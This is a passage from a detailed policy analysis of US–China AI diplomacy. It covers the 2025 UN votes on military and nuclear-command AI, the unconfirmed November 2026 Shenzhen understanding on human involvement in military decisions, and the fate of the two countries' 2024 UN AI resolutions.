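The demand about whole NC3 systems also covered areas that China was modernising. In a comparison reproduced by ORF, Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, finds that Chinese sources stress better early warning and see command and decision-making as major uses of AI in defence. ORF adds that Chinese experts have warned against trusting such systems too much. China's abstention also fits its 2024 choice of the narrow Lima sentence over the broader Seoul formula.

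China voted similarly on autonomous weapons. On 1 December the Assembly adopted a resolution calling on states to finish drafting elements of a possible international instrument on these weapons, with a view to future negotiations. The United States voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations. China therefore supported the UN's general discussion of military AI but did not back two texts that dealt more directly with particular weapons or command systems. These votes qualify Beijing's usual position that the UN should lead on AI rules.

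China's abstention is weak evidence that it had lost interest in the Lima statement, which its foreign ministry cited again the following April. China was willing to repeat the narrow promise it had made with the United States but not to endorse the broader one that Mexico proposed.

### The subject returns in 2026

Mexico was still pursuing the idea on 3 November 2026, when its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The term normally includes chemical and biological weapons, so the aim as he described it was wider than that of resolution 80/23.

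The 2025 resolution had placed AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for that autumn's session, and the summary of the Geneva exchanges on military AI was due at the same time. The 2025 votes are the latest clear record of the United States' and China's positions. It is unclear how the two countries voted on any new First Committee texts on these subjects, or whether their summits changed either country's position.

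There are signs that Washington's general objection to UN work on AI had not softened. In late November 2026, days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had written the draft, which excluded military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It was therefore not a successor to either 2025 resolution, and the European opposition suggests that American hostility to UN governance was not the only reason the vote was divided.

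Countries without nuclear weapons continued to raise the issue of AI in nuclear weapons systems elsewhere. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, ended a conference in New York by calling for human control of nuclear weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

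## The Shenzhen understanding on humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. The reported agreement is an example of the engagement outside the UN that American diplomats said they welcomed when they voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025. This Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but is much less certain, because the only known account of it comes from the American side.

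### What Bessent and Trump said

Bessent described the agreement on CNBC after flying home and counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI, and added in the same sentence that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

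Taken literally, these are three different promises. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, down to a drone's choice of route. The second would let AI take minor actions on its own. The third applies only to the start of an operation, so a commander could order an attack and leave software to run it.

Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may have meant the same thing each time. But without a written text, outsiders can't tell which version, if any, Xi accepted. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement without describing them.

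Trump's reported remarks were more general. He said he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He told APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also accepted that the technology had harmful elements and needed careful management. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to multilateral rules but not to a bilateral understanding. The "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported may or may not include the point about humans in military decisions.

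### What Beijing published

The Chinese government's account of the meeting contains one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language readout has the same sentence, and neither version mentions weapons, armed forces or military decisions.

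Xinhua also presents the sentence as Xi's view of what the countries should do. The agreement the readout records is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", Beijing's current phrase for managing the rivalry. In the Chinese version, Xi's remark on AI directly follows a passage on drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and telecom fraud. The Chinese officials named as present include the foreign minister and the vice-premier who leads the trade talks. No military officer is named, but the list ends with "and others".

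Xi's sentence is poor evidence of a specific promise about military operations, because he had been using the same phrase about AI in general for months in other settings. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in exactly the same Chinese words, that AI must always remain under human control. State television's report of that speech places the phrase after a list of civilian-sounding measures such as laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. He made a similar point to Trump at the White House in September, and Xinhua's readout links it to making AI serve human progress. The sentence could still be read as indirect confirmation, since a rule that AI must always stay under human control logically includes AI in weapons.

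As of early December, there is no public record of a Chinese official text confirming the military point, a Chinese denial, or an agreed text from either government. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Beijing's silence is a little odd, because China's 2025 arms-control white paper had already called for humans to take ultimate responsibility for weapons that use AI. Xi may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, which Bessent then described on television as a military commitment. The word "always" appears in both versions, which fits this explanation. But Xi's public phrase contains nothing like Bessent's limit to "major" actions, so either the presidents discussed something more specific in private or Bessent added the limit himself. Xi may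 also have agreed to a military commitment that Chinese officials preferred not to publish before working it out with their own armed forces.

### Compared with the Lima statement

| | Lima statement, November 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | All, apparently |
| Role of humans | "Control" over the decision | "Involved" in the decision |
| Threshold | None; any use of nuclear weapons | "Major" actions in two of Bessent's three phrasings |
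| Who announced it | Both governments, on the day | The US treasury secretary, a day later |
| In both sides' readouts | Yes | No; the Chinese readout omits it |
| Reference to an earlier statement | None; it was the first between the two countries | None in Bessent's reported remarks |

The wider scope matters because most military uses of AI don't involve nuclear weapons. Armed forces can use AI to find targets, steer drones, defend ships and break into computer networks. An accident with any of these is more likely to start a US–China war than a computer that launches nuclear missiles by itself, which neither country was planning to build.

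The separate Lima sentence on developing military AI prudently is a closer precedent for what Bessent reported. That sentence gave officers no test to apply, while "a human must be involved" gives them one that is easy to pass.

The Shenzhen standard is easy to meet because it requires only that humans be involved. A person who controls a decision can make it or refuse to make it, but a person can be involved just by supplying information, watching a screen or signing a form. Bessent's first phrasing describes decisions "that SI makes", with the human as a participant, whereas the Lima understanding left the decision to the human. He probably didn't choose his words with this difference in mind, but no other wording is available.

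Suppose targeting software produces a list of 400 sites overnight, and an officer has ten minutes to approve it. The officer is involved, and the operation does not start without human approval, but it is doubtful that the officer controls the decision, because nobody can check 400 sites in ten minutes. Udinmwen's article describes the agreement as keeping humans "in the loop", but Bessent's reported words are weaker than that American standard.

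The word "major" creates a different problem. A swarm of small drones attacking an American destroyer near Taiwan could arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the crew might set the air defences to fire automatically. Shooting down a drone is hardly a major military action, so the crew would have no reason to think the understanding applied. But if the software then mistook a Chinese patrol aircraft for a drone and shot it down, killing the people on board, the action would become major because of its result, and it would be too late to involve anyone. An understanding meant to prevent a war between two nuclear powers needs to cover small automatic decisions that can have major results, and Bessent's narrower phrasings leave them out.

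In the same interview, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead. But his reported remarks do not indicate whether a military cyberattack counts as a major military action. An AI agent can probe thousands of systems without a person approving each step, so a rule covering cyberattacks would change how armed forces work only if it were strict.

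The understanding does not define "SI", which leaves the same loophole as in the incident channel. An official could read the term narrowly and claim that the understanding covers no software in service today.

The two understandings overlap because launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action. The overlap poses a small risk to the Lima statement. If officials came to treat the Shenzhen understanding as the current US–China position on all weapons, "involved" would replace "control" for nuclear weapons, the one area where Biden and Xi had chosen the stronger word. Nothing suggests that either government intends this, and the United States has its own stricter rule for nuclear decisions. The Shenzhen understanding therefore adds to the Lima statement rather than replacing it.

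### The Declaration toward Peace

The presidents did publish one text in Shenzhen on 19 November, a three-way declaration with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text in four numbered points. The leaders pledged to reform the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

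The declaration does not mention AI, "super intelligence" or human control of weapons. The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) also printed the text that day. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists the United States first in the title, while the Chinese version lists China first.

The sentence on nuclear war repeats one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and the five recognised nuclear powers affirmed in January 2022, as the Arms Control Association notes. It concerns whether leaders should ever start a nuclear war, while the Lima sentence concerns who or what makes the decision. Neither can replace the other, because a leader can sincerely believe that nobody wins a nuclear war and still depend on a warning system that gives a false alarm.

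The revival is also relevant to why Trump has not repeated the Lima statement. He reaffirmed the sentence even though the United States had joined the 2022 version under Biden. So a connection with Biden was not enough to rule out an older nuclear commitment, although this one was also associated with Reagan, which probably made it easier to accept.

The three governments did not mention AI, or include human control in a nuclear paragraph where it would have fitted naturally. China's foreign ministry had cited the Lima sentence in its own report on nuclear weapons seven months earlier, so Chinese officials had wording available. The omission also makes it harder to blame circumstances for the lack of a text on military AI, because on the day of the reported understanding, officials from both countries were able to agree on a public document and publish it within hours.

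Human control may have been left out because Russia was unwilling to include it, or because nobody proposed it. Russia was a party to the declaration but not to the Lima understanding, and it had voted against both UN resolutions on AI and weapons in 2025. The omission therefore does not show that the United States and China had come to disagree about human control or had abandoned it.

The declaration also does not record everything the leaders discussed. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a line-by-line critique for Newsweek, Croucher (2026) points out that Trump and Putin both raised Ukraine in the talks but that the declaration does not mention it. According to the Arms Control Association, the leaders also discussed the Middle East, the Korean peninsula and the law of the sea, none of which the declaration names. Since the declaration leaves out even a war in its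 fifth year, the absence of AI from the text is weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it.

### Could the nuclear dialogue take up AI?

The promised dialogue is the most useful part of the declaration for the Lima statement, because the statement has never had a forum of its own. The phrase "reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI in warning and command systems. In his televised opening remarks, Trump said the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss cutting the number of nuclear weapons and lowering the risk that anyone would use them.

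Croucher is scathing about the dialogue's prospects and observes that it has "no date, venue, or agenda". The Arms Control Association, in more neutral terms, also found no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks. There is good reason to take this seriously, since the Geneva dialogue also began with a promise between presidents and met only once.

The three countries also have few active talks to build on. The United States and Russia met three times for a strategic stability dialogue under Biden, but Washington ended it after Russia invaded Ukraine. US–China nuclear talks stalled in 2023. Officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings in 2026 and discussed American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

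China has traditionally refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts in their arsenals. Xi called in Shenzhen for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, and in a slightly hopeful sign, the Arms Control Association noticed that his published statement did not repeat that condition. Trump, however, told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese were asking for an American cut of 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him to make. AI is unlikely to get much time if the dialogue turns into an argument about numbers of weapons. If the dialogue stays with risks, human control is one of the easier subjects, because China and the United States have already agreed on a sentence about it and would need only to bring in Russia.

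### How much weight to give one side's account

Days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that rivalry would not affect the military understanding, saying that a rule about human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

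This is true in the sense that the rule does not limit what either country may build, so neither has to give up a technological lead to comply. But armed forces also compete on speed. If Chinese drones can choose and attack targets in seconds, an American commander who waits for human approval may lose the fight, and vice versa. Both sides would be most tempted to drop the rule in that situation, and neither could easily see whether the other had done so, because a drone that needs an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

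Past announcements made by only one of the two governments have a mixed record. The second round of AI talks that China alone reported in 2024 never happened, but the White House eventually confirmed the dialogue that China announced in May 2026. The closest precedent is less encouraging for Bessent. In September, CBS News reported, the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English readout from Shenzhen still has that term only in Trump's remarks and "AI" in Xi's.

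An omission from the first Chinese readout is not conclusive either, because the foreign ministry published the Lima sentence on military AI a few hours late. This time there was no known correction more than two weeks after the meeting, so a delay is becoming a less likely explanation.

The presidents probably did talk about keeping humans in charge of military AI, and Xi probably said something Bessent could reasonably describe as agreement. It is much less clear that Xi accepted a rule with the scope Bessent described. Bessent also runs the Treasury, which has no authority over the armed forces. Trump or the Department of War would have to instruct American forces to change how they operate, and the Central Military Commission would have to do the same for Chinese forces.

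Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected that meeting to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which was to expire in January, so AI would again compete with trade for the presidents' time. One matching sentence on human control of military AI in both governments' readouts would put the Shenzhen understanding on the same footing as the Lima one.

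## The two UN resolutions that each country backed for the other

The UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions in 2024. The United States led the first, China led the second, and each co-sponsored the other's. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, both are well documented, because the UN publishes the texts and the lists of sponsors. Both resolutions still stand, but the Trump administration has rejected the development goals that the American one was meant to serve, while China has kept working on the subject of its own resolution.

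### What the Assembly adopted in March 2024

The Assembly adopted the American text, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only civilian AI and has thirteen operative paragraphs. These are the main ones:

- In paragraphs 1 and 2, the Assembly resolves to narrow the gap in AI between and within countries. It also resolves to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI in order to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda. That is the UN plan containing the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 aims such as ending poverty and hunger.
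- In paragraph 4, it calls on states to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure, funding and technology.
- In paragraph 5, it calls on states to stop using, or never start using, AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.
- In paragraph 6, it encourages states to take 17 kinds of measures. They include testing systems before release, letting users report faults and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting privacy and copyright.
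- In paragraph 13, it acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

Paragraph 6 contains the most practical measures, but the Assembly only "encourages" them "where appropriate". It also didn't ask the Secretary-General to report on what states had done.

The United States and 54 other countries put the draft forward. Another 68, including China, added their names later, bringing the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors to 123. With so many sponsors, China's signature was not a special favour to Washington. It was still a choice, since Russia, Iran and Cuba did not sign.

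### What the Assembly adopted in July 2024

On 1 July the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, resolution 78/311, also without a vote. Its subject is capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to do something themselves. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has fifteen operative paragraphs, including these:

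- In paragraph 1, the Assembly resolves to close the same gaps as in the American text and to increase cooperation on capacity-building in developing countries.
- In paragraph 5, it encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people, hold workshops, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms".
- In paragraph 6, it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.
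- In paragraph 12, it supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation.
- In paragraph 15, it asks the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries at the session that began in September 2025.

China and 27 other countries, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, proposed this draft. The United States and Russia were among the 115 countries that joined later, bringing the total in the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors to 143.

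The two resolutions overlap a good deal but would help a government in different ways. Suppose a health ministry in a poor country wants to use AI to read chest X-rays. It could use Resolution 78/265 as a checklist for testing the software before use, looking for bias in the data, protecting patients' records and having a person review the results. Resolution 78/311 would be more useful if the ministry had no suitable computers or trained staff, because it encourages other countries to help with both, although neither resolution obliges anyone to pay.

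| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | 123, including China | 143, including the United States |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Human rights | A paragraph on systems that break human rights law | Shorter, more general references |
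| UN role | Helping states reach consensus on AI | Coordinating development cooperation |
| Report requested | No | Yes |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

### What each government gained

The United States got to write the first General Assembly resolution on AI. China's later resolution reaffirms it in the preamble and copies much of its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the list of life-cycle stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The United States also won China's support for a paragraph on human rights, although the paragraph has no means of enforcement and China gave up little.

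The Biden administration argued that all this called for international action. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, told the Assembly that countries could choose together "to govern this technology rather than to let it govern us" (Besheer, 2024, *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems*, Voice of America).

China gained a leading role in the part of AI policy that matters most to many developing countries. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) called the result evidence of China's "pivotal role" in international AI cooperation. In the *South China Morning Post*, Razdan described it as a diplomatic win for Beijing.

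China did not get everything it wanted. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said it had hoped to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, according to *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But paragraph 12 gives the UN a central role only in development cooperation, a much older and less controversial idea. The preamble says only that the UN has an "important role" in AI capacity-building.

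American negotiators probably influenced the Chinese text. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the negotiations had shaped it so that it would "further the vision and approach the US set out in March", according to LatestLY's *UN Adopts Chinese Resolution with US Support on Closing the Gap*. The text also did not restrict American export controls, because a country that transfers technology only "on mutually agreed terms" can refuse to transfer it.

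In the same press appearance, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role and criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment that the new resolution called for. Almost the same words appear in paragraph 9 of the US resolution.

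Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described the Chinese resolution as the latest round in a contest for leadership in AI, while the Associated Press stressed that the two rivals were cooperating. Both descriptions fit, because each government wanted credit for leading on AI at the UN but could let the other have some without giving up much. Neither resolution limited what either country's companies or armed forces could do.

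### What the Lima readouts recorded

All three official accounts of the Lima meeting mention the mutual support. The White House readout refers to "co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions on AI", and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout says the same in a separate sentence. The ministry spokesperson's longer overview repeats that sentence and adds that the presidents affirmed the need to deal with AI risks "on this basis". The phrase "AI for good for all" appears in all three accounts and probably comes from the preamble to the Chinese resolution.

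These accounts describe what the two countries had already done. Neither president promised to co-sponsor another resolution, so neither country would break a commitment by not co-sponsoring one later.

The resolutions have no expiry date. Each remains in place unless the General Assembly replaces it with a newer text, so it can outlast a government's interest in it by many years. Their practical importance depends on whether each government still supports what they contain and acts on it.

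### Washington rejects the goals behind its own resolution

On 4 March 2025, six weeks into Trump's second term, the Assembly voted on whether to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. The draft resolution reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda. US diplomat Edward Heartney told the Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Agenda and the SDGs, and would no longer reaffirm them "as a matter of course", according to Besheer (2025) in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*.

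Heartney called the goals a programme of "soft global governance" that was contrary to Americans' rights and interests. Spotlight Nepal's *US Rejects UN 2030 Agenda And SDGs* (2025) reports that he also objected to ideas about gender and climate that he said appeared throughout them. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against the text, which passed easily. All 193 UN members had adopted the goals, and Newsday reported that this was one of the first times, if not the first, that any country had renounced them.

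Heartney's reported remarks were not about AI, but they undercut resolution 78/265 more than almost any remark about AI could have. Its full title ends with "for sustainable development". Six of its thirteen operative paragraphs mention the Sustainable Development Goals or the 2030 Agenda, and paragraph 2 gives progress on the Agenda as the purpose of promoting safe AI. The Chinese resolution depends on them less. It reaffirms the Agenda in its preamble, but only one of its fifteen operative paragraphs mentions the goals.

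In July 2025 the United States also voted against a UN ministerial declaration reaffirming the 2030 Agenda. The declaration passed by 154 votes to 2, with Iran and Paraguay abstaining. Only Israel joined the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations (2025).

That autumn the American delegation went further in the disarmament committee, saying it "rejects all references to SDGs". The United States disassociated itself from passages in at least 16 draft resolutions because they referred to the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future, a broad set of commitments the Assembly adopted in September 2024. A country that disassociates itself from a passage announces that it does not accept it, usually without trying to block the whole text. The objection to the Pact also affects AI, because the Chinese resolution looks forward to discussions of capacity-building as part of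 the Pact.

If a country reintroduced resolution 78/265 today with the same wording, the United States would presumably have to vote against it or disassociate itself from large parts of it, even though it wrote the original text.

Heartney is not reported to have criticized the resolution's practical measures, such as testing, incident reporting and the protection of personal data. A government can test AI systems before release without believing in the SDGs. In November 2026, Bessent still wanted to exchange best practices with China on testing models before release, which is close to one of the measures in paragraph 6. But there is no sign that he got the idea from the resolution, and he proposed doing it outside the UN.

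### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

A more direct test of the two countries' cooperation came soon after that speech, on 26 August 2025, when the Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the effects of AI, as well as a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI text and opposed it, but did not, although at the same meeting it did both with an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which no other country opposed.

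The United States did object six months later, in February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the panel's members. Its representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

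The vote shows how far apart the two governments had moved on civilian AI at the UN. In 2024 both had supported resolutions that encouraged research into the effects of AI and continued discussion of how to govern it, and the panel and the dialogue do little more than that. The United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might mean it would accept a different one, but it also urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. That position is hard to reconcile with resolution 78/265, which acknowledged that the UN has a unique role in building consensus on AI.

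### What China did with its resolution

China followed up its resolution while Biden was still president. It hosted a high-level UN meeting on AI capacity-building with Zambia, which had helped put forward both 2024 drafts (UN Web TV, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*). In December 2024, China and Zambia also launched a "group of friends", an informal club of UN members that cooperate on a subject. China has also run workshops for officials from developing countries, the kind of activity that paragraph 5 encourages. It is unclear whether the United States took part in any of this or objected to it.

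China kept raising capacity-building after Trump took office. At the February 2026 meeting on the scientific panel, its representative asked the experts to treat it as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

By then the subject had become part of a larger Chinese effort. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). In October it published the "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for AI rules centred on the UN and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI. In *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, Mills (2026) connects this to a gap identified by a UN advisory body: 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives.

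A new organisation outside the General Assembly could eventually compete with the UN's own work on AI, even though Beijing says the UN should lead. Joining it is also a stronger sign of support than co-sponsoring a resolution, because membership usually involves more work and expense. In 2024, 143 governments backed the Chinese resolution by adding their names to a list. Far fewer have signed up to the new organisation so far.

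China has done things that the resolution recommends and has continued to ask others to do the same. This doesn't prove that the resolution caused China's later activity, since Beijing wanted closer ties with developing countries long before 2024.

### The divided vote of November 2026

The latest vote on civilian AI came in late November 2026, when the Second Committee considered a Russian draft. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, which is close to the subject of both 2024 resolutions. This time there was no consensus, and the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes and 42 according to Sputnik, the Russian state agency. The full Assembly was to consider it in December.

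The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Unlike in February, many other countries also had objections. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds. Even Zambia abstained, because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

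It is unclear how China voted. The headline "China Backs UN Rules" in Mills's report refers to China's general position on AI. A yes vote would fit that position, but Beijing might have seen little value in a text that split the developing countries it was courting.

American opposition in this vote is weaker evidence than the objection in February, because the United States had specific complaints that many of its allies shared in some form. Disagreement was also common in the committee that day, with recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved. The United States opposed one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

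### Did either country back the other's texts again?

There is no public record of either country co-sponsoring an AI resolution led by the other in 2025 or 2026. They had few obvious chances, since neither is known to have led a major AI text in the General Assembly in those years. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the scientific panel, the Netherlands and South Korea spoke for the text on military AI, Mexico led the text on nuclear command, and Russia wrote the civilian draft of November 2026.

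The two countries' votes on other countries' texts are therefore better evidence about the relationship than their lack of co-sponsorship. China voted yes on the scientific panel and on military AI, while the United States voted no on both.

The two governments also had less reason to exchange support. In 2024 the Biden administration wanted broad backing for its own approach at the UN, so it had reason to help China with a second resolution. The Trump administration thinks the UN should largely stay out of AI, so it has no use for Chinese support there and little to offer in return.

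### A verdict on each resolution

The United States wrote resolution 78/265 and has since disowned it, though never by name. It expressly rejected the goals the resolution was meant to advance, and it later told the Assembly that two modest UN bodies on AI exceeded the organisation's mandate. A defender of the administration could reply that American officials still support some of the safety measures in paragraph 6, and that these measures matter more than the language about development. That is a fair point about American AI policy, but a government that denounces a resolution's stated purpose has abandoned the resolution, even if it still wants to test AI models. China has not rejected it.

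Resolution 78/311 survived only as a Chinese project, because China still promotes AI capacity-building at the UN while American support for the resolution lapsed. The rejection of the SDGs damages this text too, but less, because a country can train officials or share software without mentioning the goals. The US is also not known to have made any statement against the resolution or capacity-building itself. Washington could still return to the subject fairly easily, for example by offering training on American AI systems, although it would probably do so under its own name and outside the UN.

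## Why the understandings were dropped and some of their content came back

By the end of 2025 the United States had let the AI dialogue with China lapse, rejected the goals of its own AI resolution at the UN and voted against two UN texts on military AI. Less than six months later, Trump agreed with Xi to start talking about AI again. Most likely, the dialogue had already stalled when Trump took office, his team saw little value in it, and nobody was responsible for reviving it. Then, in April 2026, a new AI model that was alarmingly good at hacking gave the US Treasury a reason to start again. Much of this is inference, because few officials have explained their decisions publicly, and most of those who have are Americans who worked for Biden.

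### A policy of dominance

In his first week back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Biden had used it to direct agencies to lead international work on managing AI risks, as Camp and Bachman explain. On 23 January Trump signed an order that made it US policy to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance". Washington was also paying more attention to Chinese competition because the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just unveiled a strong model, R1.

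Revoking Biden's order removed a general mandate for AI diplomacy, but the talks with China came from a promise between two presidents, and Trump could have continued them without any order. Vice President JD Vance also left some room for diplomacy in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development, but said he would welcome international rules that helped the technology grow.

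The administration had already been silent about the talks for six months when it published its AI Action Plan in late July 2025, so the plan cannot have caused the silence, though it probably helped to prolong it. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the plan as hostile to international AI governance and says that many people in the US government and AI industry could not tolerate cooperation with China. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the American aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

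NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, gives the hawkish case against talks about risk. According to this argument, China knows it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so China gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Anyone who believes this will see a discussion of AI safety as a Chinese trap. Sullivan said Chinese officials had the same suspicion about American proposals.

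This explanation does not account for the return of the talks, because the policy stayed the same when they resumed. In September 2026, four months after agreeing to the new dialogue, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The pursuit of dominance made talks about risk easy to neglect but did not rule them out.

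### The people who ran the channel

Two officials led the American side at the Geneva talks, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign policy. Within six months of Trump's inauguration, both institutions had lost most of the people who could have organised a second round.

| Date | Office | What changed |
|---|---|---|
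| 22 January 2025 | NSC | The White House told 160 career officials on loan from other agencies to clear their desks |
| Early April 2025 | NSC, technology | The White House dismissed the senior director, whom Trump's own team had appointed |
| May 2025 | NSC, Asia | The White House fired the China team |
| 11 July 2025 | State Department, critical and emerging technology | The department fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office |
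| 11 July 2025 | State Department, cyberspace and digital policy | The department fired between nine and eleven people and began splitting up the bureau |

Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's co-leader in Geneva, worked at the NSC from 2021 to 2025 (Aspen Security Forum, *Tarun Chhabra*). By February 2026 he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic (USCC, *Tarun Chhabra Bio*, 2026).

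*The Purge* (Curlee 2026) gives the most detailed account of the NSC cuts. Policy staff fell from 186 at the end of Biden's term to fewer than 50 by June 2025. The new senior director for China was among those who tried to restart regular meetings between agencies in the first weeks, but the White House chief of staff had the meetings suspended. An AI delegation like the one in Geneva, with officials from the White House, State and Commerce, would have needed such meetings to agree on a position.

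Julia Curlee ran the NSC's intelligence programmes and lost the job in the April dismissals, so her harsh tone is unsurprising. But reports from the time support the outline of her account. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan to halve the NSC's staff of about 350 and move many of its powers to other departments. The Taipei Times (2025) repeated a Financial Times report that the senior director for Asia had kept his post but lost his entire staff.

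The State Department envoy's office, which Seth Center was leading at the time of the Geneva talks, coordinated diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The department told Congress it would close the office and move its work to the cyber bureau, but then laid off people in both. One official said most of the subject experts in the envoy's office had lost their jobs, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. Some Foreign Service officers stayed on after the July firings, but their future was uncertain, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

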